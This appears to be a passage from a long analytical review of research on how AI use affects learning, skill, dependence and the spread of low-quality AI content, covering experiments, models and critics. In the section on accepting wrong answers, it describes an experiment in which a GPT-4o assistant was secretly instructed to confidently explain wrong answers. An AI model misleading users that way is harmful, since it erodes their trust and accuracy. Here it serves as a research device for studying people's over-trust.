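Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model of a student who divides her effort between research and writing. Both add to her knowledge, and her essay improves as she knows more and puts more effort into writing. She cares about her knowledge and the essay, and each extra bit of effort tires her more than the last.

In a simple numerical example, each unit of research or writing produces one unit of knowledge. Each unit of knowledge adds one point to the essay, and each unit of writing adds another point directly. The student values a unit of knowledge and a point on the essay at 1 each. The burden of an effort of *x* is *x*²/2, which grows at a rate of *x*, so she keeps going until *x* equals the value that each unit of effort brings her.

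- **Without AI**, a unit of research is worth 2 to her, 1 for the knowledge and 1 for the better essay, so she puts in 2 units. A unit of writing is worth 3, because it also improves the essay directly, so she puts in 3. She ends up with 2 + 3 = 5 units of knowledge.
- **With AI as a tutor**, suppose that research becomes half as productive again. A unit of it is now worth 1.5 × 2 = 3, so she does more. Her knowledge is 1.5 × 3 + 3 = 7.5.
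- **If AI also writes the essay**, her own knowledge no longer improves what she hands in. A unit of research is worth only 1.5 and a unit of writing, such as taking notes, only 1. Her knowledge is 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25.

The same AI therefore raises one student's knowledge by 2.5 and lowers another's by 1.75. With these numbers, a class gains on average if fewer than about 59% of its students delegate.

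The student may delegate even if the AI writes a worse essay than she would. With a tutor's help, her own essay would be worth 3 + 7.5 = 10.5 points. But because writing it takes effort, she is better off delegating once the AI's essay is worth about 7.4 points. If she has something else to do with the time, she will accept an even worse one.

This affects how far the Middlebury result applies elsewhere. Students in the lab could do little with the time they saved, while students at home have many other uses for it. GPT-4o also wrote worse essays than current models do. But better AI is a better tutor, which in this model gives students a reason to keep writing, so it isn't clear which effect will be larger. Contractor and Reyes point out that even students who cared only about their marks used to learn something, because they had to read and write to get them. If students can get the marks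 by using AI, that incentive disappears.

Contractor and Reyes built the model to explain results they already had, so the fact that it fits is not strong evidence for it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Study time partly explains why students using AI did worse in Barcaui's study in Rio but better at Middlebury. In Rio, students with ChatGPT stopped after little more than half the time the others took. At Middlebury, students with and without AI worked for about the same time. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same as those students. Time can't explain the Turkish result, though, since those students practised in scheduled classes.

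How students used AI explains more of the difference. The Turkish students mostly asked for the answer, while the Middlebury students mostly asked for explanations. The tasks also differed in how much students could learn from an answer. A student who asks how CRISPR works gets facts that may be on the test, but one who asks for the solution to a combinatorics problem gets a number that doesn't help solve the next problem.

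Randomised experiments also suggest that the way learners use AI matters. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same underlying model, but only GPT Base did harm. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners away from simply taking answers. In four, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests without AI. In the fifth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. In the sixth, students learned no more from a specially designed programming tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. Results in Shen and Tamkin's experiment also differed by how developers used the assistant, but the developers chose how to use it, so that comparison wasn't randomised.

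The delay before the test explains the least about why these results differ. The gain at Middlebury roughly halved in a week, although this could be chance. Continued halving would leave almost no gain after 45 days, but it could not produce an 11-point loss. The Turkish students did worse even though they were tested in the same class session. In another experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite, children who learned to program with an AI code generator did no better than others at first and somewhat better a week later, the opposite of what critics would expect.

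These explanations are still tentative. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found that the length of the intervention, the type of task and the version of the model made no significant difference to the results. Differences between studies are hard to detect this way and may still exist, but nobody has shown that study time or type of use explains most of the variation.

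On average, the experiments do not support the claim that AI makes students learn less. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments, including the Turkish one, in which students worked with or without AI and later took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored an average of 0.19 standard deviations higher. But most of the 14 experiments were short and closely supervised, and few resemble doing homework alone the night before it is due.

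### Homework, assignments and exams

Nobody knows exactly how often students delegate work to AI when unobserved. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Delegation was less common at Middlebury, where 9% of AI users only delegated and 27% did so some of the time.

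Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs that students were delegating work to AI in ten years of records from ALEKS, an American website for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and moving a graph on the screen. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems, by 26.9% over eleven quarters. The relative drop was 31.3% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no noticeable change in fifth grade. In ALEKS placement tests for college, students also got faster at word problems, but only when unsupervised.

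The students also seem to have learned less. On word problems in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would lower the share of correct answers from 60% to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. AI seems the likely cause, since it is hard to think of another that would make students better at word problems when unsupervised and worse when supervised.

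The fall in learning is much less certain than the fall in study time. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the true drop in the odds could be from 2% to 44%. The records don't show who used AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the company has no obvious interest in reporting that students learn less on its own website.

If students can delegate their work to AI, a good assignment is weak evidence of what they know. This limits what one can conclude from an experiment described in OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), in which more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop. Students had ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. Those with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale, and their work contained more ideas and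 looked more like that of experts. The training did not raise scores, but it led students to produce a wider range of ideas and to explain better when those ideas might fail. Students who had both ChatGPT and the training showed the benefits of each.

OpenAI took part in the research and sells ChatGPT, so it has an interest in the result. That isn't a reason to doubt the result, because AI also improved the work students did with it in the other experiments. The Turkish students, for example, did 48% better during practice. But OpenAI's account describes no later test without ChatGPT, so the "gain" in its title can refer only to the work students handed in. OpenAI also concedes that when AI can polish an answer, the answer reveals less about what the student understands. The training result is more useful to teachers, because it suggests that students can use ChatGPT without their ideas becoming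 narrower, at least if someone first teaches them to question their own reasoning.

Teachers can also change the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students in 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The trial was much larger than the Turkish study, and two researchers from that study, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on it. Instructors designed their own AI tools with technical help. Most of the tools gave an answer only after students had attempted the problem or explained their reasoning. Others played a company's managers, whom students had to question. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later, and compared exam results with those of earlier years.

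Scores on exams taken without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers counted each class equally and by 0.32 when they counted each student equally. The plausible range runs from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. Students in the other classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial mainly compares AI that a teacher designed with whatever students were doing anyway. Some of the gain may also come from the thought that instructors put into redesigning their courses. The trial is still the strongest evidence that AI can help students learn more over a whole term, and it suggests that teachers can do better than GPT Tutor, which only avoided harm.

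### Whether people get worse at thinking

The claim that AI weakens people's minds goes further than the claim that students learn less with it, since a student who skips algebra practice may fail an algebra exam without becoming any worse at thinking. The broader claim rests mostly on three studies from 2025, none of which tested it.

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote short essays. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one wrote unaided. Electrodes on the scalp measured connectivity, or how closely the activity of different parts of the brain moved together. Connectivity was strongest in the people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own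 essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

Only 18 people returned for the fourth session, the part of the study that bears on lasting effects. Nine of them, who had previously used ChatGPT, now wrote without it. These nine showed weaker connectivity than the unaided group had in its third session, though not as weak as in that group's first. But they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the unaided group had already practised twice before its third session. Lack of practice explains the difference at least as well as any harm from ChatGPT.

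Lower connectivity also doesn't necessarily mean lower ability. Someone who lets ChatGPT write has less to do, so we would expect less brain activity. Brain activity can also fall as people get better at a task. The study did not measure whether the ChatGPT users later became worse at thinking than they had been before, so it cannot show a lasting decline. Their failure to quote from their own essays is more telling, because it suggests that they had hardly taken in what they submitted, but this finding concerns only one essay.

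Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT had made people stupid or damaged their brains. Participants had used ChatGPT for at most a few essays, but many readers still drew conclusions that the data didn't support. In EDUCAUSE Review's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025), Kate Hurley, then a student, describes the study's idea of "cognitive debt" as the possibility that AI may "permanently erode" people's critical thinking, creativity and memory.

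Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people in Britain found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with a strong correlation of about −0.68 (−1 would mean that one falls in perfect step as the other rises, and 0 that they are unrelated). Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, quotes Gerlich's view that AI reduces people's opportunities for deep thought. His survey is equally compatible with the reverse, that people who dislike thinking hard turn to AI more. Differences in age and education may also explain part of the correlation, since the youngest group, aged 17 to 25, relied on AI most and had the lowest scores, while people with higher degrees scored better. Much of the survey also relied on people's descriptions of their own habits, and those who like to think of themselves as independent may report both less AI use and more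 critical thinking. Hurley suggests, partly based on these results, that regulators might set age limits for some AI tools, but a survey taken at one moment can't support that.

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Many said their effort had moved from producing work to checking it and fitting it together. Thinking less about a task may be reasonable if AI does it reliably. The finding is about work done with AI, so it doesn't show whether these people could still do the work without it.

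People's own impressions of how AI affects their learning are a poor guide. The Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less. At Middlebury, students who hadn't had AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had used it guessed 3 points, which was close. People can misjudge AI's effects in either direction, so surveys in which they say it has made them lazier or sharper are weak evidence.

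Experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun come closer to showing how thinking changes. As Dolan reports, several thousand people learned about a topic from either a chatbot's summary or ordinary web search. Those who used the summary made less effort and then wrote shorter, less factual and less original advice for others, even when both groups had received the same facts. The web, which Carr blamed for shallow reading, was the more demanding way to learn. The summary group learned one topic less deeply, but Melumad and Yun did not test whether the group would also be worse at learning the next.

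To test for lasting decline, researchers would have to measure how well people think without AI, let some of them use it for years while the rest go without, and then test everyone again on tasks they hadn't been giving to AI. No study has done this, and it would be hard to find people willing to avoid AI for that long.

Psychological research on training gives some reason to expect that basic mental abilities would survive reliance on AI. Dolan describes a 2026 review by Trent Cash, Megan Kelly, Brooke Macnamara and Evan Risko, which distinguishes learned skills, such as algebra or diagnosis, from basic capacities, such as attention and working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds). Skills need practice, so the reviewers think that people who leave them entirely to AI will almost certainly lose them or never gain them. Basic capacities hardly grow when people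 practise particular tasks, so they probably don't shrink much when people stop. This is an argument by analogy, and it mostly concerns people whose minds have already developed. The reviewers leave open whether AI is riskier in early childhood, and the example of fourth-graders using calculators is a reason to study that question.

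## How people and organisations come to depend on AI

A person depends on AI if they would find it hard to go back to working without it, and not everyone who uses it every day would. Two translators, for example, might both let a model write every first draft. One could go back to drafting by herself next week and would only lose some time. The other hasn't translated a page unaided in four years, and her agency now sets deadlines that nobody could meet without machine drafts. Their usage records might look identical, but only the second translator is dependent, because she has lost some of her skill and the people around her have adjusted to AI. Critics of technology wrote about both problems long before chatbots.

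### Forster, Ellul and Illich

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation with distant friends. Its attendants serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", each knowing his own part, until nobody understands the whole. When the Machine starts to fail, the bathwater stinks and a poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain bitterly at first, then put up with it, and most die when the Machine stops. Forster noticed that people who can no longer do without a machine may also be unable to repair it, and may lower their standards as it gets worse, though a story isn't evidence that this happens.

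The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a reason why people would not turn back before it was too late. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean any method people choose for its efficiency, including methods of management and propaganda. He argued that once somebody finds a more efficient method, competitors have to adopt it, and solving the problems it causes requires more technique. This pattern fits the American recruiters who told Surati and colleagues that they used AI because applicants were using it. But Ellul left very little room for choice, and people do sometimes choose. The Hollywood screenwriters' contract, for example, lets writers decide whether to use AI.

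Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, made a more testable argument in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). He said cars have a "radical monopoly" when they have reshaped a city so much that walking is impractical, because shops have moved to the outskirts and motorways cut through the neighbourhoods. Unlike an ordinary monopoly, this doesn't require one company to sell all the cars, and competition between car makers doesn't help pedestrians. Similarly, a choice between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini doesn't help someone who would rather use none of them.

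Illich's idea suggests looking at the disadvantages of doing without AI, such as lost fees, missed deadlines or hours spent trying to reach a human in customer service. If these disadvantages keep growing, people can become dependent on AI without losing any skill. Laboratory experiments miss this kind of dependence because they test one person at a time and don't change everybody else's habits.

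### The feedback loop

Lost skill can make dependence feed on itself. A worker who uses AI gets less practice, less practice lowers her skill, and lower skill makes AI more attractive for the next task. A simple formula illustrates the effect of use on skill. Suppose that skill, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and that a worker gives AI a share *u* of her work. She learns at a rate *g* from the work she does herself and forgets at a rate *d* when AI does it. Each month:

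- Practice adds *g*(1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) to her skill. She gains more if she does more of the work herself and if she has more left to learn.
- Lack of practice takes away *d* × *u* × *s*.

Her skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

*s* = *g*(1 − *u*) / (*g*(1 − *u*) + *du*)

With *g* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.05, skill settles near 0.89 if she gives AI a fifth of her work, 0.67 if she gives it half and 0.18 if she gives it nine-tenths. The first tasks she hands over reduce her skill only slightly, and later ones reduce it much more. The decline is also slow. Even at nine-tenths, a fully skilled worker would take about a year to lose half the skill she will eventually lose. The rates *g* and *d* are invented for illustration.

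The formula holds the share of work given to AI fixed, so it leaves out the last step of the loop. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) derive the same formula, then assume that people use AI more whenever it does better than they do alone. In their model, a worker eventually either does all the work herself at full skill or hands it all over and loses the skill, depending on where she started.

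In their model, workers become dependent on AI more easily as it gets better. With the rates above, if a worker and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, she moves towards handing everything over once she gives it more than 67% of her work. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold is 33%, and at 0.9 it is 18%. If the AI does the task perfectly, her use of it only grows.

This all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption that people look only at how well the work is going now. Somebody who enjoys the work, or expects to need the skill later, may keep practising even if AI does the work better. Huang and Vishnoi offer the model to show what could happen, not as a forecast for real workers.

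However, foreseeing the loss doesn't always prevent it. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models an employer who knows exactly how much skill workers will lose by using AI. If the rates in one of the paper's illustrations are read as yearly, and AI's own contribution is assumed to be as large as a fully skilled worker's, the employer does best by giving AI an eighth of the work. Output rises by 11% at first, then falls as the worker's skill fades. After about seven years it drops below its starting level, and it eventually settles 1.6% below that level. The employer still benefits overall, because it discounts the future by 10% a year and the gains come before the losses. But a worker whose pay follows her output, and who discounts the future by only 2% a year, would have been better off without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

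Better AI can increase dependence without reducing output. If AI's contribution in this example is 50% larger, the employer gives the AI three-eighths of the work, and output settles about 5% higher than without AI. The worker's unaided skill falls by more than a third, but this does no harm as long as the AI keeps working.

### Taking the AI away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when people lose access to AI. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The assistant already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. A button let people skip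 any problem.

| | People analysed | Solve rate after AI | Solve rate without AI | Skip rate after AI | Skip rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Experiment 3, reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The large gap in the first experiment is misleading. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to leave out those who couldn't do fractions, but with GPT-5's help they could still pass this test. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak performers stayed in the AI group.

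The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone had AI. It also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples, which was removed when the other group lost its AI assistant. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers gave up most often, skipping 13% of the final problems and solving 65%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5% and solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who chose not to use it at all solved 89%, far more than the group that never had one. More able or determined people had probably chosen to work alone. If so, those who asked for answers may have been less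 able or determined from the start, although the easy problems at the beginning didn't reveal a difference.

A session of about 15 minutes is too short for people to forget fractions. The people without AI had just practised, and one of the three final problems was identical to one they had already done. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone feels harder than before. If they are right, the loop of dependence can start before anyone has lost skill. But they tested people immediately, so the effect may have worn off by the next day.

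Participants also had very little at stake. They earned about $3 whether they solved the problems or skipped them, and some may have seen no point in doing by hand what a machine had just been doing for them. A nurse calculating a dose while the computers are down has much more reason to persist. Together with the school and university experiments on unaided tests, the study makes it plausible that asking AI for answers leaves people less ready to work alone, but it can't show that months of AI use make them dependent.

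### Accepting wrong answers

People who notice an AI's mistakes have a reason to use it less, but Shaw and Nave (2026) found in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people often don't notice them. The study used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

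In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. It had secret instructions to answer some questions correctly and to confidently explain the tempting wrong answer to others. People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time and followed 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than people without AI. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny rather than handing over part of a task and staying in charge of it.

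The 80% figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of that influence. People with the assistant averaged about 51%, against 46% for people without it, even though the assistant was wrong roughly half the time. As Shaw and Nave acknowledge, deferring to AI can be sensible.

In another of their experiments, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and got immediate feedback. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without these incentives. But they got only 45.5% of questions right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% without AI. Their average with AI was 63.3%, so the unreliable assistant did not improve their accuracy even when they had reason to try hard.

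Feedback may matter more than effort in learning whether to trust an AI assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%. The questions were so hard that students in an earlier test did no better than guessing. Participants could therefore hardly check the assistant against their own knowledge, and somebody who has lost a skill is in the same position.

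AI can also make people less aware of what they don't know. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happened even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so the effect of more reliable advice remains untested.

The assistants in all these experiments made far more mistakes than a current model would on similar questions. People lose less by trusting a better model, but they get less practice at spotting errors and have less reason to look for them.

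### Whether safety research neglects dependence

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) define over-reliance as handing tasks to AI at the expense of one's own abilities. They are concerned about both deskilling and addiction, and argue that AI companies and safety researchers have largely ignored these risks. Addiction goes further than dependence, because an addict repeatedly fails to control a habit and continues despite serious harm.

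A keyword search of technical documents that seven leading AI developers published between 2022 and 2025 found that the companies regularly discussed hate speech, dangerous content, misuse and factual errors, but seldom the effects of over-reliance. The search also covered the titles and abstracts of papers at major AI conferences. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Across the conferences searched, two papers concerned addiction and none concerned deskilling.

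Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons. Laws and customers put pressure on companies to prevent hate speech and false information. A harmful answer is also easy to identify, whereas a skill fades over months of answers that are each harmless. Companies have little reason to encourage people to use their products less, and university researchers tend to follow the industry's agenda. These explanations are plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard say that they based them heavily on their own perceptions.

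A few missed papers would not explain the gap between 10 papers and 2,000, but a keyword search does miss papers that use other words, and companies have done some relevant research elsewhere. Anthropic ran Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though lonely people may also use it more.

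There is stronger evidence that researchers neglect these risks than that the risks are large. Chalkidis and Søgaard treat the Polish colonoscopy study as proof that AI made doctors worse, but it was a before-and-after comparison, which cannot establish that AI was the cause. They also note that AI addiction is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has good figures on how common it is. They want assistants to ask users more questions and, for vulnerable people, to enforce time limits.

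### Organisations that can no longer do the work

An organisation can lose a skill even if every employee is competent at their current job. The best-documented case is that of the accountants who forgot how to do routine tasks after using an automated system for more than ten years. The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose loss of value must be recorded each year. When managers replaced it with a less automated system, clients had major problems, according to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*.

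Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, explain how the accountants lost the skill. Because the software worked well, staff and managers became complacent. The accountants paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped maintaining their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully, which made them rely on it more. One of them said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". The accountants remained responsible for the results, but neither they nor their managers had to notice the loss while the software was running. This was ordinary rule-based software, and it covered only one part of the job.

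*The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that a firm's records show what it saves on wages by using AI but not the skill it loses, so a manager can make a sensible decision on the figures available and still leave the firm unable to do the work. Productivity figures can mislead too, because today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who learned their trade before it existed, as Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out.

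Organisations also depend on the few companies that sell the strongest models. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off most of the access to Claude it had given Windsurf, a maker of coding software. News outlets had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A backup supplier doesn't always help. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for much of the web, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours.

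OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after the country's data-protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. More people also began using tools that get around such blocks. The episode shows a serious disruption rather than lost skill, but programmers had only had ChatGPT for four months and now hand over far more of their work to AI.

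Some people depend on a particular model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who had built routines around GPT-4o, or become attached to it, protested so strongly that OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most people had evidently switched without much trouble, but that 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people.

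### When dependence is safe

Defenders of AI can reply that people depend safely on many technologies. Nearly everybody in a rich country relies on electricity, piped water and food grown by strangers, and few would want to give them up. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues themselves say that people must accept losing obsolete skills to benefit from technology. Drivers with automatic cars, for example, don't need to practise changing gear. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook somebody always carries and trusts can be part of their mind. On this view, testing people without their AI may make as little sense as testing their eyesight without their glasses.

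This is a good reply to the claim that dependence is harmful in itself. But the familiar examples have protections that AI often lacks. A power cut is obvious at once, whereas a wrong answer from AI can look like a right one. Hospitals have generators, many engineers know how to repair the grid, and in many countries regulators limit what suppliers can charge. A calculator almost never makes mistakes, so its owner doesn't need to check it.

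AI users are less tied to a single supplier than users of the power grid, because several companies sell similar models and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A firm that keeps a copy of one can go on using it even if the developer goes out of business or raises its prices. Keeping a copy doesn't protect the firm from the model's errors, so it also needs feedback that exposes mistakes in time, or people who can still recognise them.

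Whether a firm should pay to keep people in practice depends more on rare long failures than on common short ones. Suppose that a firm loses $20,000 for each working day without AI, and that keeping enough staff in practice to prevent this loss costs $60,000 a year. If the AI fails on two days a year, the firm loses only $40,000, so practice isn't worth the money. But suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of losing the AI for 125 working days, perhaps because of a legal dispute. This adds an expected loss of $50,000 a year, and practice becomes worthwhile. (All the figures are invented.)

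Firms can also lose more output to staff practice as AI improves, much as Bainbridge expected of industrial plants. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose staff are slower than its AI, so every hour of practice lowers current output, and staff need more practice as failures become rarer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems that divide work between people and AI should give junior staff tasks just beyond their ability, so that practice also trains new experts.

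A single firm may reasonably decide that this costs too much, since it can hire outside help in an emergency. But if all its competitors decide the same and use the same supplier, they will all need help on the same day, and there may be nobody left to hire.

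## How cheap AI-generated content spreads and what it costs to check

People can avoid depending on AI by never using it, but they still have to deal with what others make with it. This includes slop, which can earn money for the people who make it but takes up the time of readers, editors and reviewers. Complaints about this imbalance are older than ChatGPT. In 2013 the programmer Alberto Brandolini joked that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

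### What people mean by "slop"

*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the word "slop" to about 1400 and to Old English terms for dung and slime. It later came to mean pig feed and kitchen waste. By 2010, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were applying it to films and other entertainment that they thought lazy and interchangeable. People began using it for AI-generated content after image generators came out in 2022. The programmer Simon Willison helped spread this use in 2024 by comparing slop to email spam.

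Dictionaries define "slop" differently. Cambridge's definition, added in June 2025, covers any online content of very low quality, "especially" if AI made it. Merriam-Webster, which chose "slop" as its 2025 word of the year, also says that people usually produce it in quantity. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary also specifies that the user didn't ask for it.

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) describe three features that most slop shares, though they think no strict definition is possible. The first is superficial competence, meaning that it looks like skilled work but lacks substance. The second is asymmetric effort, since it takes far less work to make than the same thing would without AI. The third is that it suits mass production. An office memo with perfect grammar and no substance has all three features, and so does "Shrimp Jesus", a type of photorealistic image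 that spread on Facebook.

Ordinary users pay more attention to visible faults. Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums. People complained about distorted bodies, misspelt signs, incoherent stories, invented facts and many videos of kittens being mistreated. They also blamed platforms for pushing this material at them, though some enjoyed it. Li and Banks therefore include both the platforms' role and the audience's disagreement in their definition of slop. Their sample shows what the phrase means to people who already use it. Most of the discussion is about video, and several of the forums exist to mock AI's failures.

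Definitions of slop based on visible faults will probably soon be outdated, because newer models make fewer mistakes. The difference in effort remains even if the output is flawless. Some opponents of AI already call everything made with it slop. Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the file-transfer software curl, objects to this in *ignore the slop* (2026). He thinks the word implies that something is wrong or misleading, whereas the AI-assisted bug reports he now receives are mostly correct.

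### Why people make so much of it

Cheap production changes which content is worth publishing. Suppose, using invented figures, a website earns $5 in advertising for every thousand views. An article that a freelancer writes for $200 needs 40,000 views to pay for itself, while an AI-generated article that costs ten cents needs 20. The owner can publish 10,000 AI articles for $1,000 and recover the money if one of them reaches 200,000 views, even if nobody reads the rest. The owner can therefore publish them all and see which attract readers, whereas a publisher who pays writers has to consider each article in advance.

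Platforms could discourage this if they could tell how much care went into a piece, but their ranking systems rely largely on what viewers do, such as clicking, watching to the end and sharing. People do these things with slop too. Li and Banks describe a one-minute AI video that reached 186.5 million views, in which a poor ginger cat's partner leaves him for a rich white cat. TikTok pays creators partly according to how widely their videos spread. A Facebook vice-president has said that the company's system treats AI-generated posts like any others.

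Madler (2026) points out in *SlopShape* that Google's rule against mass-produced pages concerns their purpose. Google penalises pages made mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines wrote them. This is sensible because people wrote plenty of junk for search engines before ChatGPT, but a page's purpose is as hard to observe as the effort behind it.

Kommers and colleagues explain the amount of slop more sympathetically. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply, because nobody could afford to make things that would please only a handful of viewers, such as a video of one's own grandmother walking on the moon. They also warn critics against snobbery. In 1939 the art critic Clement Greenberg attacked mass-produced "kitsch" in terms that would fit AI content well, and two of his targets, the songs of Tin Pan Alley and the paintings of Norman Rockwell,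 now have a secure place in American culture. These arguments defend the grandmother video well, because somebody asked for it, but they are weaker as a defence of 10,000 articles written to attract search traffic.

A song can earn streaming royalties without any listeners. Many streaming services pool subscribers' money and divide it according to the number of plays, so fake plays take money from real musicians, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. Suppose a pool of $1 million covers 250 million real plays. If a fraudster's software adds 10 million fake ones, he takes 10/260 of the pool, or about $38,500, from everyone else. Ten million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but he can avoid this by using AI to generate 10,000 songs and playing each a thousand times. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a North Carolina man, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million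 in royalties in this way.

### How much of the web AI writes

A 2022 report by Europol, the European police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025). The share in 2026 was far lower in the two most careful counts, although their results seem inconsistent.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center ran random English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The marketing firm Graphite also sampled Common Crawl and found that AI had generated about half of new articles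 (*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*).

| | Pew, all pages | Pew, dated pages | Graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of page | Any | Any with a publication date | Articles and lists of at least 100 words, with a date |
| When published | Any time | Since 30 November 2022 | January to March 2026 |
| What counts as AI | A score of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | The same | Mostly AI-generated |
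| Share | 10% | 35% | 50% |

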